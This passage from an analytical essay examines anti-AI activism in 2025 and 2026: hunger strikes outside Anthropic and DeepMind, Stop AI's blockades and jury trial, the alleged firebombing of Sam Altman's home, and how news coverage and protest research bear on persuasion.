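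Reichstadter believed he spoke for many others. In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, he says he has talked to a great many people on the street, and that many of them immediately agreed that AI was going to kill everyone. Some surely did agree, but people who stop to talk to an activist aren't a random sample, and some may be too polite to contradict a man on hunger strike.

Some of the people the strikes attracted were already activists, which makes their interest weaker evidence of wider discontent than interest from newcomers to protest would have been. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old who considered starting her own fast, had met Reichstadter three months earlier at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies. In London, Waite spoke to Adil, a student who had helped organize pro-Palestinian protests and called the strike "really shocking and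 interesting."

Plenty of people who fear AI as much as Reichstadter does have never gone on hunger strike, but that doesn't show they are insincere. His interviewer asked why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, wasn't fasting too. Reichstadter answered that people can find many reasons not to do things. One good reason is that a person may doubt that a hunger strike would work.

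### When hunger strikes win concessions

The best-known hunger strikers have been prisoners, who have leverage that Reichstadter lacked. A prison is responsible for keeping its inmates alive, so if one refuses food, the authorities have to force-feed him, make a concession, or explain his death.

Even hunger strikers in prison tend to win small concessions. In January 2026, a British prisoner on hunger strike won a meeting with the prison's governor and improvements to mail, clothing and visits, Common Dreams reported. Other strikers were awaiting trial over protests linked to the group Palestine Action, and their demands included immediate bail. According to CNN (2026), the government replied that no government could agree to their demands and that bail was for judges to decide. One of these strikers, Heba Muraisi, won a move to a prison closer to her family.

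Bernama's *Three Palestine Action activists end hunger strikes after 73 days* (2026) reports that three of these strikers started eating again. Their supporters said the government had met a key demand by denying the defense company Elbit Systems a £2 billion contract. The government could have had other reasons for that decision, so it is harder to credit to the strike than a prison transfer that a striker personally asked for.

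Timing also complicates the Irish case, because a hunger strike's results may come after it ends. Margaret Thatcher's government refused the republican prisoners' demands while ten of them died, then let the inmates wear their own clothes within days of the strike's end.

Attention is sometimes enough to end a hunger strike. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainians stuck on Russian-Georgian border end hunger strike following consular visit* (2025) describes a strike by Ukrainian men whom the authorities were holding in a basement on the border. The men had demanded their release, but they ended the strike after a diplomat visited them and took an interest in their case.

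The closest comparison to Reichstadter may be Richard Ratcliffe, who was also a free man. In 2021 he fasted for 21 days to press the British government to do more for his wife Nazanin, whom Iran had detained. He stopped without an agreement. In *Richard Ratcliffe ends hunger strike*, Amnesty International UK said it hoped the public outcry had had some influence behind the scenes. Iran let her leave about four months later, after Britain paid an old debt, and nobody can say how much the fast contributed. Ratcliffe also had advantages that the AI strikers lacked. He was campaigning for a sympathetic, named victim, the government had a duty to her as a citizen, and members of both Houses of Parliament supported him.

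These cases suggest that a hunger strike is more likely to work when the striker makes a specific request to someone who can grant it and has a duty to the striker. Reichstadter's request for a meeting was specific and easy to grant, but Anthropic did not have him in custody and could wait for him to go home. His demand that the company abandon its main business was far larger than anything the strikers in these cases clearly won. The cases can't show how often hunger strikes succeed, because strikes that win something are more likely to make the news.

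In the day-16 interview, Reichstadter cited a more ambitious precedent, the 1963 campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, in which thousands of schoolchildren marched against segregation and many went to jail. He credited it with leading directly to the Civil Rights Act. The comparison is weak in one important respect. The Birmingham police turned dogs and fire hoses on the marchers, and the pictures appalled the country. Anthropic left Reichstadter sitting in his chair, so his protest produced much less striking pictures.

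### The critics and the strikers' replies

Some of the harshest criticism came from people who share the strikers' fear of AI. Mikhail Samin argued on LessWrong that a hunger strike can be very powerful if it has a just demand, a wise strategy, a group of supporters and a target who must either give in or look like a villain. He thought these strikes did not meet those conditions, since AI companies would not realistically give in to a few outsiders. He urged the strikers not to risk their lives and accused them of acting because they felt powerless.

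Trazzi replied that most of this applied to Reichstadter and not to him. He said his own demand was modest and consistent with what Hassabis had already said about safety. Samin conceded the first point but answered that the promise would achieve almost nothing, because the other companies would never all agree to stop unless the American government made them. Samin suggested asking Hassabis to call for the government to stop everyone instead. Another commenter thought the demand was clever because DeepMind could accept it without losing anything, and the campaign for a pause would gain a great deal of publicity.

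Samin was right that the promise alone wouldn't stop anyone, but he seems to have undervalued it. If several chief executives had publicly said they would accept a collective halt, legislators would have found it harder to argue that the industry would never tolerate one. Trazzi made roughly this argument when he told Business Insider that enough such statements would produce global coordination. That is too optimistic, because coordination would also need verification, but the statements would have been a start.

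A commenter on a copy of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that a hunger strike can coerce its target or attract public attention, but that this one would do neither. The commenter thought it would impress only people already worried about AI and might encourage them to harm themselves in the same way, and reported the post to the moderators so that fewer people would see it. Another forum member replied that effective altruists dismiss protest too quickly. After reviewing the research on large nonviolent protests, this person was about 90 percent confident that they work, but admitted that the evidence might not apply to hunger strikes.

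The hostile commenter was right about coercion but partly wrong about attention. Trazzi's *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* reports that The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News all covered the strikes, so news of them reached far beyond effective altruism. This coverage doesn't show whether the strikes persuaded anyone there. The worry about imitation was also reasonable, since Trazzi and Sheremet both followed Reichstadter's example within a week.

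People who don't share the fear had a simpler objection. One reader of the strikers' statements answered that current technology could never become real AI, which would mean the men were starving themselves over an imaginary danger. The strikers usually replied that the companies' own leaders had acknowledged the risk. Hassabis and Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Sheremet thought anyone who says this should act on it. This argument is strong against Hassabis and Amodei but less effective against a skeptic, who can say the executives are wrong too.

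### From three strikers to a campaign

Trazzi had promised Samin that he would look back on the strike at the end of the year, and he later released a 22-minute documentary in response. It is his own account of his own protest, so it is probably favorable. The stronger evidence in his favor is that he led the Stop the AI Race march in San Francisco in March 2026, where protesters made the same demand of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that he had made of Hassabis. Futurism reported that Reichstadter also attended.

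The strike had made Trazzi known, which presumably helped him gather a crowd, but some of the marchers came from PauseAI and QuitGPT, so he was partly drawing on people who were already active. By July his group was trying a less dangerous way to keep up the pressure, one that let volunteers take turns. The Los Angeles Times' *They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat* (2026) describes a plan to stand outside Anthropic every day until the company met the group's demands.

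The next hunger strike outside Anthropic began on 23 November 2026, four days after the company's shares started trading. Elliot Callender, 22, wants the company to stop work on recursive self-improvement. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end his fast. Some are far-reaching, such as the ratification of a treaty that halts AI research, or Anthropic stopping all AI development and spending at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for such a treaty. Others concern only Callender himself, such as his health falling below limits he has set or his finding a better use for his time.

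Those last two conditions make his strike safer than an open-ended one, but also easier to wait out. Callender said he could go 40 days or more and that this would be bad press for Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. A second protester joined him for a planned four-day fast, and several people sat with him at a table of empty plates on Thanksgiving. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment for *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026). Pho (2026) reported in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that Callender was on his tenth day without food on 2 December.

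Callender's most realistic condition is that Anthropic put a warning on all its products under the heading "AI might kill everyone". The company had already told investors in its share prospectus that AI could end humanity, so he is asking it to tell its customers something similar. He has said he will take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agrees.

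## Blockades, a jury trial, and fears of violence

People who chain a company's front doors shut are harder to ignore than the hunger strikers who targeted Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because the police have to remove them and a court may have to decide whether they committed a crime. Stop AI counted on this. In October 2024, *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* set out a plan to block the gate of an OpenAI office repeatedly until a court kept the protesters in jail, and then to argue at trial that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. The organizers hoped that an acquittal would leave them free to keep blocking the entrances, but one jury's acquittal doesn't bind the next.

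Stop AI eventually got a trial in San Francisco in 2026 and lost. The jurors were answering a much narrower question than what they thought of AI, so the verdict is not a small sample of public opinion about it.

### From a padlock to a jail sentence

On 22 February 2025, Guido Reichstadter chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut. He then sat in front of them with several others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. Sam Kirchner, who had founded Stop AI with Reichstadter, said through a bullhorn that the company "should not exist" if it was building something it admitted could kill everyone. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reported that the offices were closed that Saturday.

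OpenAI called 911. Police told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

The group had staged blockades before. Stop AI had announced that Kirchner and Reichstadter would stand trial in January 2025 for blocking an entrance twice and a road once the previous autumn. That trial apparently never took place, since Kaufmyn was later the first member to stand trial in the city.

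The defendants wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify. In November 2025, a member of their public defender team served him with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater. Testifying would have required him to answer the group's accusations under oath, which no hunger striker had gotten an executive to do. A judge threw out the subpoena in December at the request of Altman's lawyers, Gazetteer SF reports.

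By the time the trial opened, Kaufmyn was the only defendant. Kirchner had disappeared. Reichstadter had gone back to OpenAI in December 2025 despite a court order to stay away, and police had booked him into the county jail. It is unclear how the charges against either man ended.

In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on four misdemeanor counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. The last count also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning, so a conviction on it doesn't mean there was a riot.

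Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues", Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The statute exempts constitutionally protected activity, which may explain the decision, but the press coverage relies on Mishaan's account. The dismissal was a partial win for protesters, since the trespassing conviction stood. Some outlets missed the dismissal, including Democracy Now!, whose *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* still listed interfering with a business among her offenses in August.

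The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, but good-conduct credits reduced the term to seven. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order. News coverage does not mention an appeal against the conviction.

Kaufmyn reported to jail on 14 August, aged 69. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) used the phrase "first in the world" in its headline, but Reichstadter had been in the same county's jail eight months earlier. Kaufmyn is more accurately the first person known to have served a sentence for protesting against AI.

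David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, suggested that Kaufmyn could go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk", NDTV reports. Parks broke the segregation rule she was protesting, whereas Kaufmyn does not object to trespass law. The bigger difference is in public support. Tens of thousands of people in Montgomery refused to ride the buses for more than a year after Parks's arrest, while about 20 people came to the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial and about 20 came to the one after her sentence.

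Kaufmyn had also been jailed for short periods before, over nuclear disarmament and international conflicts. Her participation, like Reichstadter's, is therefore weak evidence of wider opinion. She knows more about computing than most protesters, but she told KQED she had learned of the danger from presentations.

### California's necessity defense

Kaufmyn and her co-defendants readily admitted blocking the doors. They argued that the blockade was justified under the necessity defense, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. California's standard jury instruction lists six elements, and the defendant must prove that each is more likely true than not. This is a lower standard than the proof beyond a reasonable doubt required of the prosecution.

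| What the defendant has to prove | Difficulty for someone who blocks an AI company's doors |
|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | The harm is a forecast, and experts disagree about its date and likelihood |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | She could have protested on the sidewalk, lobbied legislators or gone to court |
| Her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided | Little difficulty, if the building is empty |
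| She actually believed the act was necessary | Little difficulty, since she was willing to go to jail |
| A reasonable person would also have believed it was necessary | Locking a closed office does not stop a training run elsewhere |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | None |

Expert testimony helps most with the first element. Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, testified for Kaufmyn about how hard it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. Kaufmyn had said before the trial that there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Even jurors who believed this might not have seen a danger up to three years away as an emergency.

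The second and fifth elements are harder. American courts have usually been unsympathetic to protesters who plead necessity, because there is nearly always something lawful left to try. Stop AI could answer that lawful protest had failed and time was running out. But lawful protest isn't necessarily an inadequate alternative because it failed, and losing a political argument doesn't give people a right to block doors. It also isn't clear how the blockade was supposed to prevent extinction. The publicity might eventually have led to a ban, but the same argument could be made for almost any crime that gets press coverage.

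When the trial began, the judge had not yet decided whether to allow the necessity defense. Press reports do not give his final instructions to the jury. Krueger later said that the jury had rejected the defense, which implies that the judge let the jurors consider it. If the judge used the standard instruction, they had to decide whether Kaufmyn had committed the offenses and, if so, whether the six elements excused her. ynet also reported that the jury was not convinced that her fear justified breaking the law.

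### Tolerance for a blockade

The verdict can't show how many of the twelve jurors accepted frontier AI. A juror could have agreed with all of Russell's testimony, and even thought that AI was likely to kill everyone, but still voted to convict because she thought Kaufmyn should have moved to the sidewalk. A juror who thought the danger was science fiction could have cast the same vote.

It is better evidence about blockades. In California all twelve jurors have to agree on a criminal verdict, so one person who refused to convict could have caused a mistrial. Suppose that a tenth of San Franciscans would have refused because they thought people were entitled to shut OpenAI's doors. A randomly chosen jury would include none of them with probability

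0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

which is not surprising. If a third of the city felt that way, the probability would be under 1 percent. Real juries aren't random, because lawyers can exclude people with strong opinions, and some jurors who sympathized with Kaufmyn may have felt bound to follow the judge's instructions. Still, the verdict suggests that few San Franciscans would overlook the law for the sake of an AI blockade.

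Stop AI's failure to win an acquittal is very weak evidence about public acceptance of AI, though an acquittal would have been quite informative. Suppose the invented observer, who starts with a probability of 0.30 that the public has withdrawn its acceptance, considers a protester who admits chaining a door. She expects a jury to convict with probability 0.85 if acceptance has been withdrawn and 0.95 otherwise. The conviction lowers her estimate only to 0.28. An acquittal would have raised it to 0.56, because she considered that verdict three times as likely if acceptance had been withdrawn. Juries do occasionally acquit protesters who admit what they did, as a British jury did with activists who had destroyed a genetically modified crop.

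Both sides overstated what the trial was about. Before it began, Stop AI said that ordinary jurors would be "asked about the extinction threat" for the first time in history. Kaufmyn said afterwards that the verdict had made her "disappointed in humans", as if the jurors had ruled on that threat. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said that the verdict sent "a resounding message" that protesters can't endanger public safety to get what they want. But the evidence described in her press release was about a padlock on a closed office and people who wouldn't move a few feet, and her office had no objection to the same protest on the sidewalk.

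Jenkins has been at least as severe with protesters for other causes. *Jenkins sends a Trump-like message with bridge protester trial*, a 48 Hills article that is very critical of her, describes her decision to try peaceful bridge protesters for felonies. Kaufmyn faced only misdemeanors, so that prosecution is unlikely to have reflected special official sympathy for AI companies.

Protests of this kind continued after the verdict. On 10 August, four days before Kaufmyn went to jail, 13 students occupied OpenAI's office in Washington for two hours before they were removed, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*. Police arrested more people at sit-ins in San Francisco and New York in November. Stop AI began to turn toward City Hall because, as Kaufmyn put it, legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies. That change of target weakens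 the old argument for blocking doors, since it implies that protesters can appeal to legislators instead.

### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

Stop AI's blockades were illegal but nonviolent. In November 2025, the group came to fear that one of its founders was about to become violent.

According to the group's statement, which accompanies a copy of WIRED's *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices*, Kirchner assaulted another member who had refused to give him access to money. The member was Matthew Hall, the group's interim leader. Kirchner had made remarks renouncing nonviolence, and Hall feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI kept Kirchner from the money, told the police about its fears and expelled him. The group says that he accepted responsibility when members met him later that day, and that they did not believe at that point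 that he was an immediate threat or had a weapon.

On the morning of Friday 21 November, members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. They alerted security staff at the major AI companies. Shortly before 11:00, someone called 911 about a man who was allegedly threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. In a recording, a police dispatcher named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside and circulated three photographs of him. It also advised employees to remove their badges when they left and not to wear clothes with the company's logo. Later that day, a senior member of its security team wrote that there was no sign of an active threat.

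Kirchner also missed a court hearing that day in the blockade case, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. He was still missing in July 2026. No attack took place, and no court has tested the accusations against him. At a livestreamed press conference on the first day of her trial, Kaufmyn appealed to him to get in touch.

The group deserves credit for warning the police and the companies it wants to shut down about its own co-founder, even though doing so considerably hurt its reputation. But it ended its public statement with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum reasonably found this really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were anxious that the co-founder might hurt them.

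PauseAI US responded that it had nothing to do with Stop AI. Its director, Holly Elmore, has said of Kirchner and Reichstadter that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. PauseAI US had worked with Kirchner on a lawful protest outside OpenAI in February 2024, before he helped found Stop AI.

Membership in a group this small can be hard to determine. Stop AI wrote in April 2026 that it had removed both founders in 2025, yet Reichstadter spoke at the press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated with the group. When someone in the movement does something alarming, it may be true that he isn't a member of a group, but he may still have been close to it.

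### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most serious known attack came on 10 April 2026. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, of Spring, Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outer gate. Less than an hour later, they say, he went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that he had traveled from Texas to kill Altman (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He was carrying a document that listed the names and addresses of AI executives.

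The state charges include the attempted murder of both Altman and a security guard, ABC17 News reports. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", and said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). At a July hearing, she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported. A court has yet to decide between the prosecution's and the defence's claims.

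His reported connections to the protest groups are slight:

- **PauseAI:** He joined its public Discord server, an online forum open to anyone, about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) adds that he had no role in the group and attended no events.
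- **Stop AI:** He joined its online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. After a firm yes, he stopped posting, according to the group.

Both accounts come from the groups themselves, which have an interest in minimizing the connection. PauseAI's is somewhat more credible because it includes an embarrassing detail. After the attack, one of its moderators began deleting the man's messages, as the group usually does when it bans someone, and stopped when others realized that investigators might need them. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes one message from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." An activist might write the same thing about a petition, though it sounds sinister in hindsight.

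Both groups condemned the attack, and the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "despicable and utterly indefensible".

If the allegations are true, one person felt strongly enough about AI to try to kill someone. Like the hunger strikes, the attack is almost no evidence of how many others agree. If he was psychotic, even his own conviction is in doubt, because taking a serious personal risk is good evidence of sincerity only when the person is thinking clearly. Ordinary people's reactions to the attack, such as whether many of them excused it, would be better evidence of public opinion.

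### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

After the attack, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has followed both groups for years, made the accusation in more detail to Goldman. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but argues that people who keep insisting extinction is imminent should expect a few young, anxious followers to take drastic action, even if nobody tells them to. She thinks OpenAI's lockdown in November 2025 should have been a warning.

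The charge is plausible. If a frightening message reaches ten million people and one in a million is prone to violence, it has reached ten dangerous people. The message's logic is also worrying, because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that attacking them is self-defense. Stop AI's argument in court, that the danger excuses breaking the law, is a step toward that conclusion.

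The elements of the necessity defense that Kaufmyn struggled to meet would be even harder to meet for an attack on a person. Killing one chief executive would not stop his company, let alone its rivals, and it would probably discredit everyone who wants a pause. Protesters who take the danger very seriously therefore have a strong practical reason to reject violence, as well as a moral one. This reasoning may not persuade someone in acute psychosis.

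The accusation also applies to more people than Weiss-Blatt's remarks suggest. Kaufmyn explained her blockade by citing Altman, who had described the worst outcome of AI as "lights out for all of us". If warnings about extinction are irresponsible because an unstable person might hear them, AI executives should stop making them too. But if the warnings are true, people need to hear them despite how one listener in millions might react, though speakers can still phrase them carefully.

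Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is too easy to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of protest groups, and that ignoring their concerns can cause resentment. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence in the early nineteenth century after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery.

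PauseAI goes further and argues that groups like it make violence less likely. Without organized, peaceful movements, it says, frightened people would act alone with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly wants to "give people something other than violence to do". The two known cases offer little support for this, because Kirchner helped run a nonviolent group and Moreno-Gama had spent two years on the server of another. But they are a badly biased sample, since reporters would be unlikely to hear about a desperate newcomer whom a PauseAI volunteer persuaded to write to a senator instead.

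The groups do have specific rules on conduct. Volunteers at PauseAI US sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organizers consult the authorities and building security before a protest and turn away signs that could suggest violence, such as pictures of blood. One volunteer's job is to keep people from blocking the sidewalk. Stop AI allows members to break the law but bans talk of violence on its forum.

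Such rules work best on people who want to stay. A volunteer who likes the group will change her sign to comply, and an organizer who frightens his colleagues can be reported, as Kirchner was. But Moreno-Gama left after he asked Stop AI what the rule was and got a clear answer, and the forum's moderators had no further influence over him.

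## How the press covered the protests, and how protest moves opinion

Very few people have seen an AI protest in person, and the rest hear about the marches, hunger strikes and blockades from the news. Reporters and editors therefore largely decide whether a protest comes across as an argument about AI or a story about peculiar people, which affects how far it can change minds. If a protest does change minds, later polls are harder to use as a check on whether it reflected public opinion at the time.

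### The protest paradigm

Media researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for the press's habit of emphasizing oddity and disorder over the protesters' arguments. Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee introduced the idea in 1984 in a study of Hong Kong newspapers, and American researchers later identified its typical features. A story that fits the paradigm opens with arrests, costumes or chants and relies heavily on police and other officials as sources. It portrays the protesters as out of step with ordinary people and gives their reasons late, if at all.

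Reporters can fall into this habit without disliking the protesters. An arrest is newer than a claim about superintelligence and easier to confirm before a deadline.

Hostile coverage influences how audiences see a protest. In a 1999 experiment, Douglas McLeod and Benjamin Detenber showed viewers television reports about an anarchist protest. The reports differed in how strongly they favored the status quo. Viewers of the more hostile reports were more critical of the protesters and less critical of the police, and they thought fewer people supported the protest. Coverage can therefore mislead people about public opinion, and someone who would join only a popular cause may stay home.

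### Fifteen headlines

Politico's report on PauseAI's first protest was mixed. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, fairly called the five-person demonstration "puny", but he also set out the group's two demands, an end to the release of ever more powerful systems and an international treaty, and noted that influential people had similar goals. Politico would not normally profile a protest this small, but ChatGPT was six months old and the heads of Google and OpenAI were touring Europe, so editors wanted stories about AI.

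The hunger strikes of September 2025 produced headlines that mentioned both the fasting and the reason for it, including Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) and those of articles by The San Francisco Standard and by Zhou in The Epoch Times. Business Insider also published a first-person essay by Trazzi, *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), which explains why he feared that models such as GPT-5 were nearing dangerous capabilities. He probably would not have been given that space without the strike.

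Coverage was much worse for the movement in December 2025, after Sam Kirchner disappeared and OpenAI locked down its offices. Politico published *The 'unhinged' group at the edge of the AI debate*, and The Atlantic published *The Strange Disappearance of an Anti-AI Activist*. A headline in The San Francisco Standard presented Kirchner's alleged "death threats" as fact.

In 2026, several outlets reported on Wynd Kaufmyn's conviction and jail sentence for the OpenAI blockade, including Local News Matters in *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) and The Guardian in *The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message*. Shugerman's *At 69, she’s the first person jailed for protesting AI* (2026) opens with Kaufmyn tailoring an old pair of jeans and planning her birthday dinner just before going to jail. That same week, Bishop's *Protesters dressed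 as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (2026) described demonstrators who entered the company's lobby with balloons and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI."

The table sorts 15 articles by what they lead with. "Demand" covers what the protesters want and why, "spectacle" means unusual or personal details, and "threat" means lawbreaking by the protesters or danger from them. Some headlines are shortened.

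| Date | Source | Headline | Lead | Demand or reason in the headline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Volpicelli, Politico | The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels | Spectacle | Yes |
| September 2025 | Business Insider | The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes | Demand | Yes |
| September 2025 | The San Francisco Standard | Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end to AI | Spectacle | Yes |
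| September 2025 | Zhou, The Epoch Times | Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco Calling for Stop to AI Development | Spectacle | Yes |
| December 2025 | The San Francisco Standard | Cops still searching for 'volatile' activist whose death threats shut down OpenAI office | Threat | No |
| December 2025 | Politico | The 'unhinged' group at the edge of the AI debate | Spectacle | No |
| December 2025 | The Atlantic | The Strange Disappearance of an Anti-AI Activist | Spectacle | No |
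| June 2026 | Local News Matters | Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters | Threat | No |
| July 2026 | Hindustan Times | Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation | Demand | Yes |
| August 2026 | Wilkins, Futurism | Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office | Threat | No |
| August 2026 | Shugerman, The San Francisco Standard | At 69, she's the first person jailed for protesting AI | Spectacle | No |
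| August 2026 | The Guardian | The first anti-AI protester to be jailed has a message | Spectacle | No |
| August 2026 | Bishop, GeekWire | Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue | Spectacle | No |
| September 2026 | Africanews | Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears | Demand | Yes |
| October 2026 | KQED | 'Freeze AI Now': Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters | Demand | Yes |

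Eleven of the 15 articles lead with spectacle or threat, as the protest paradigm predicts. But seven of the eight articles about marches, rallies and hunger strikes still give the demand or the reason for it in their headlines, while none of the seven about crimes, arrests or the search for Kirchner does. The exception among the eight is Bishop's article, and the costumes in that case were presumably meant to make a point about AI systems that escape human control.

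The coverage seems to depend more on the protesters' tactics than on a general prejudice against them. Fifteen articles are too few to settle this, and the sample isn't random because it overrepresents the best-known events. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, the 2023 Politico headline could easily be classified as leading with the demand. And when a jury convicts someone, it is reasonable to lead with the conviction because that is the news.

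Headlines also make coverage look less substantive than it is. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) is mostly about the protesters' complaint that workers' pension funds would have to absorb the losses if AI companies' share prices collapsed, which the headline doesn't mention.

### What reporters turn up for

Two outlets can describe the same march so differently that readers would not recognize it. Africanews reported that marchers in San Francisco on 17 September 2026 wanted a global treaty to limit the capabilities of advanced AI, and that they asked the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare a local AI state of emergency. The summary of *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes about two dozen people expressing "their disapproval of artificial intelligence".

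Financial Express quoted the July march's demand for a pause that depends on other companies pausing too, but called the marchers "AI-hating". That is a strange description of people whose proposal would leave every existing AI system running. The outlet also put the crowd at about 400, roughly twice the figure in Hindustan Times.

When Kaufmyn's trial opened, Stop AI called a press conference on the steps of City Hall, where she and the researcher David Krueger would explain their case. The group emailed a press release about it, but Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came. Kaufmyn blamed the short notice, since she had learned of her court date only the previous Thursday, and said that many people were probably watching the livestream.

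When she went to jail in August, the story reached readers in several countries, and some of the coverage included much of her argument. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* reported her call for a global ban and Stuart Russell's view that companies should have to meet rigorous safety guarantees. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* quoted her at length. Her jail sentence probably brought her reasons to more readers than a well-attended press conference would have.

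The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AI safety was a bigger story by August. More than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies had signed a letter warning that AI could advance beyond humanity's ability to understand or control it. Still, one person with a padlock can get more coverage than 200 people on a lawful march. That gives activists who want attention an incentive to get arrested, and it makes the amount of coverage a poor measure of public concern.

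### Which protests persuade

Charles Tilly argued that protesters gain standing through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, but the idea went untested for years. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested it on Belgian national and regional politicians. They made several versions of a television news item about a demonstration, varying these four qualities, then showed each politician one version and asked for their views.

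The size and unity of a crowd had the clearest influence on politicians. Those who saw a larger or more united crowd attached more importance to the issue and moved closer to the protesters' position. These effects were modest compared with those of politicians' existing opinions, which best predicted their answers. But the effects did not depend on whether a politician already sympathized with the cause, so even opponents responded somewhat to a big crowd.

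Wouters ran similar experiments on ordinary citizens for *The Persuasive Power of Protest* (2019), adding diversity as a fifth display. Citizens were generally more supportive when the displays were stronger, largely because they found the protesters easier to identify with.

These results are mostly bad news for the AI protest groups, whose crowds are small. A crowd of nurses, illustrators and people who fear extinction is diverse, which should help with citizens, but it may look less united to a politician. Hunger strikers show extraordinary commitment, but commitment wasn't one of the displays that moved the politicians most.

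Both sets of experiments used professional-looking news items that clearly showed the crowd's size and behavior. Real coverage of AI protests is much less clear, as the conflicting counts of the July march show. The experiments also measured opinions minutes after people had watched a single item, and those opinions may not last.

### Extreme tactics and the radical flank effect

For *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments to test whether disruptive tactics put people off. They preregistered three of them, fixing their plan of analysis in advance. Participants read about either moderate protests or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property. The movements included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump.

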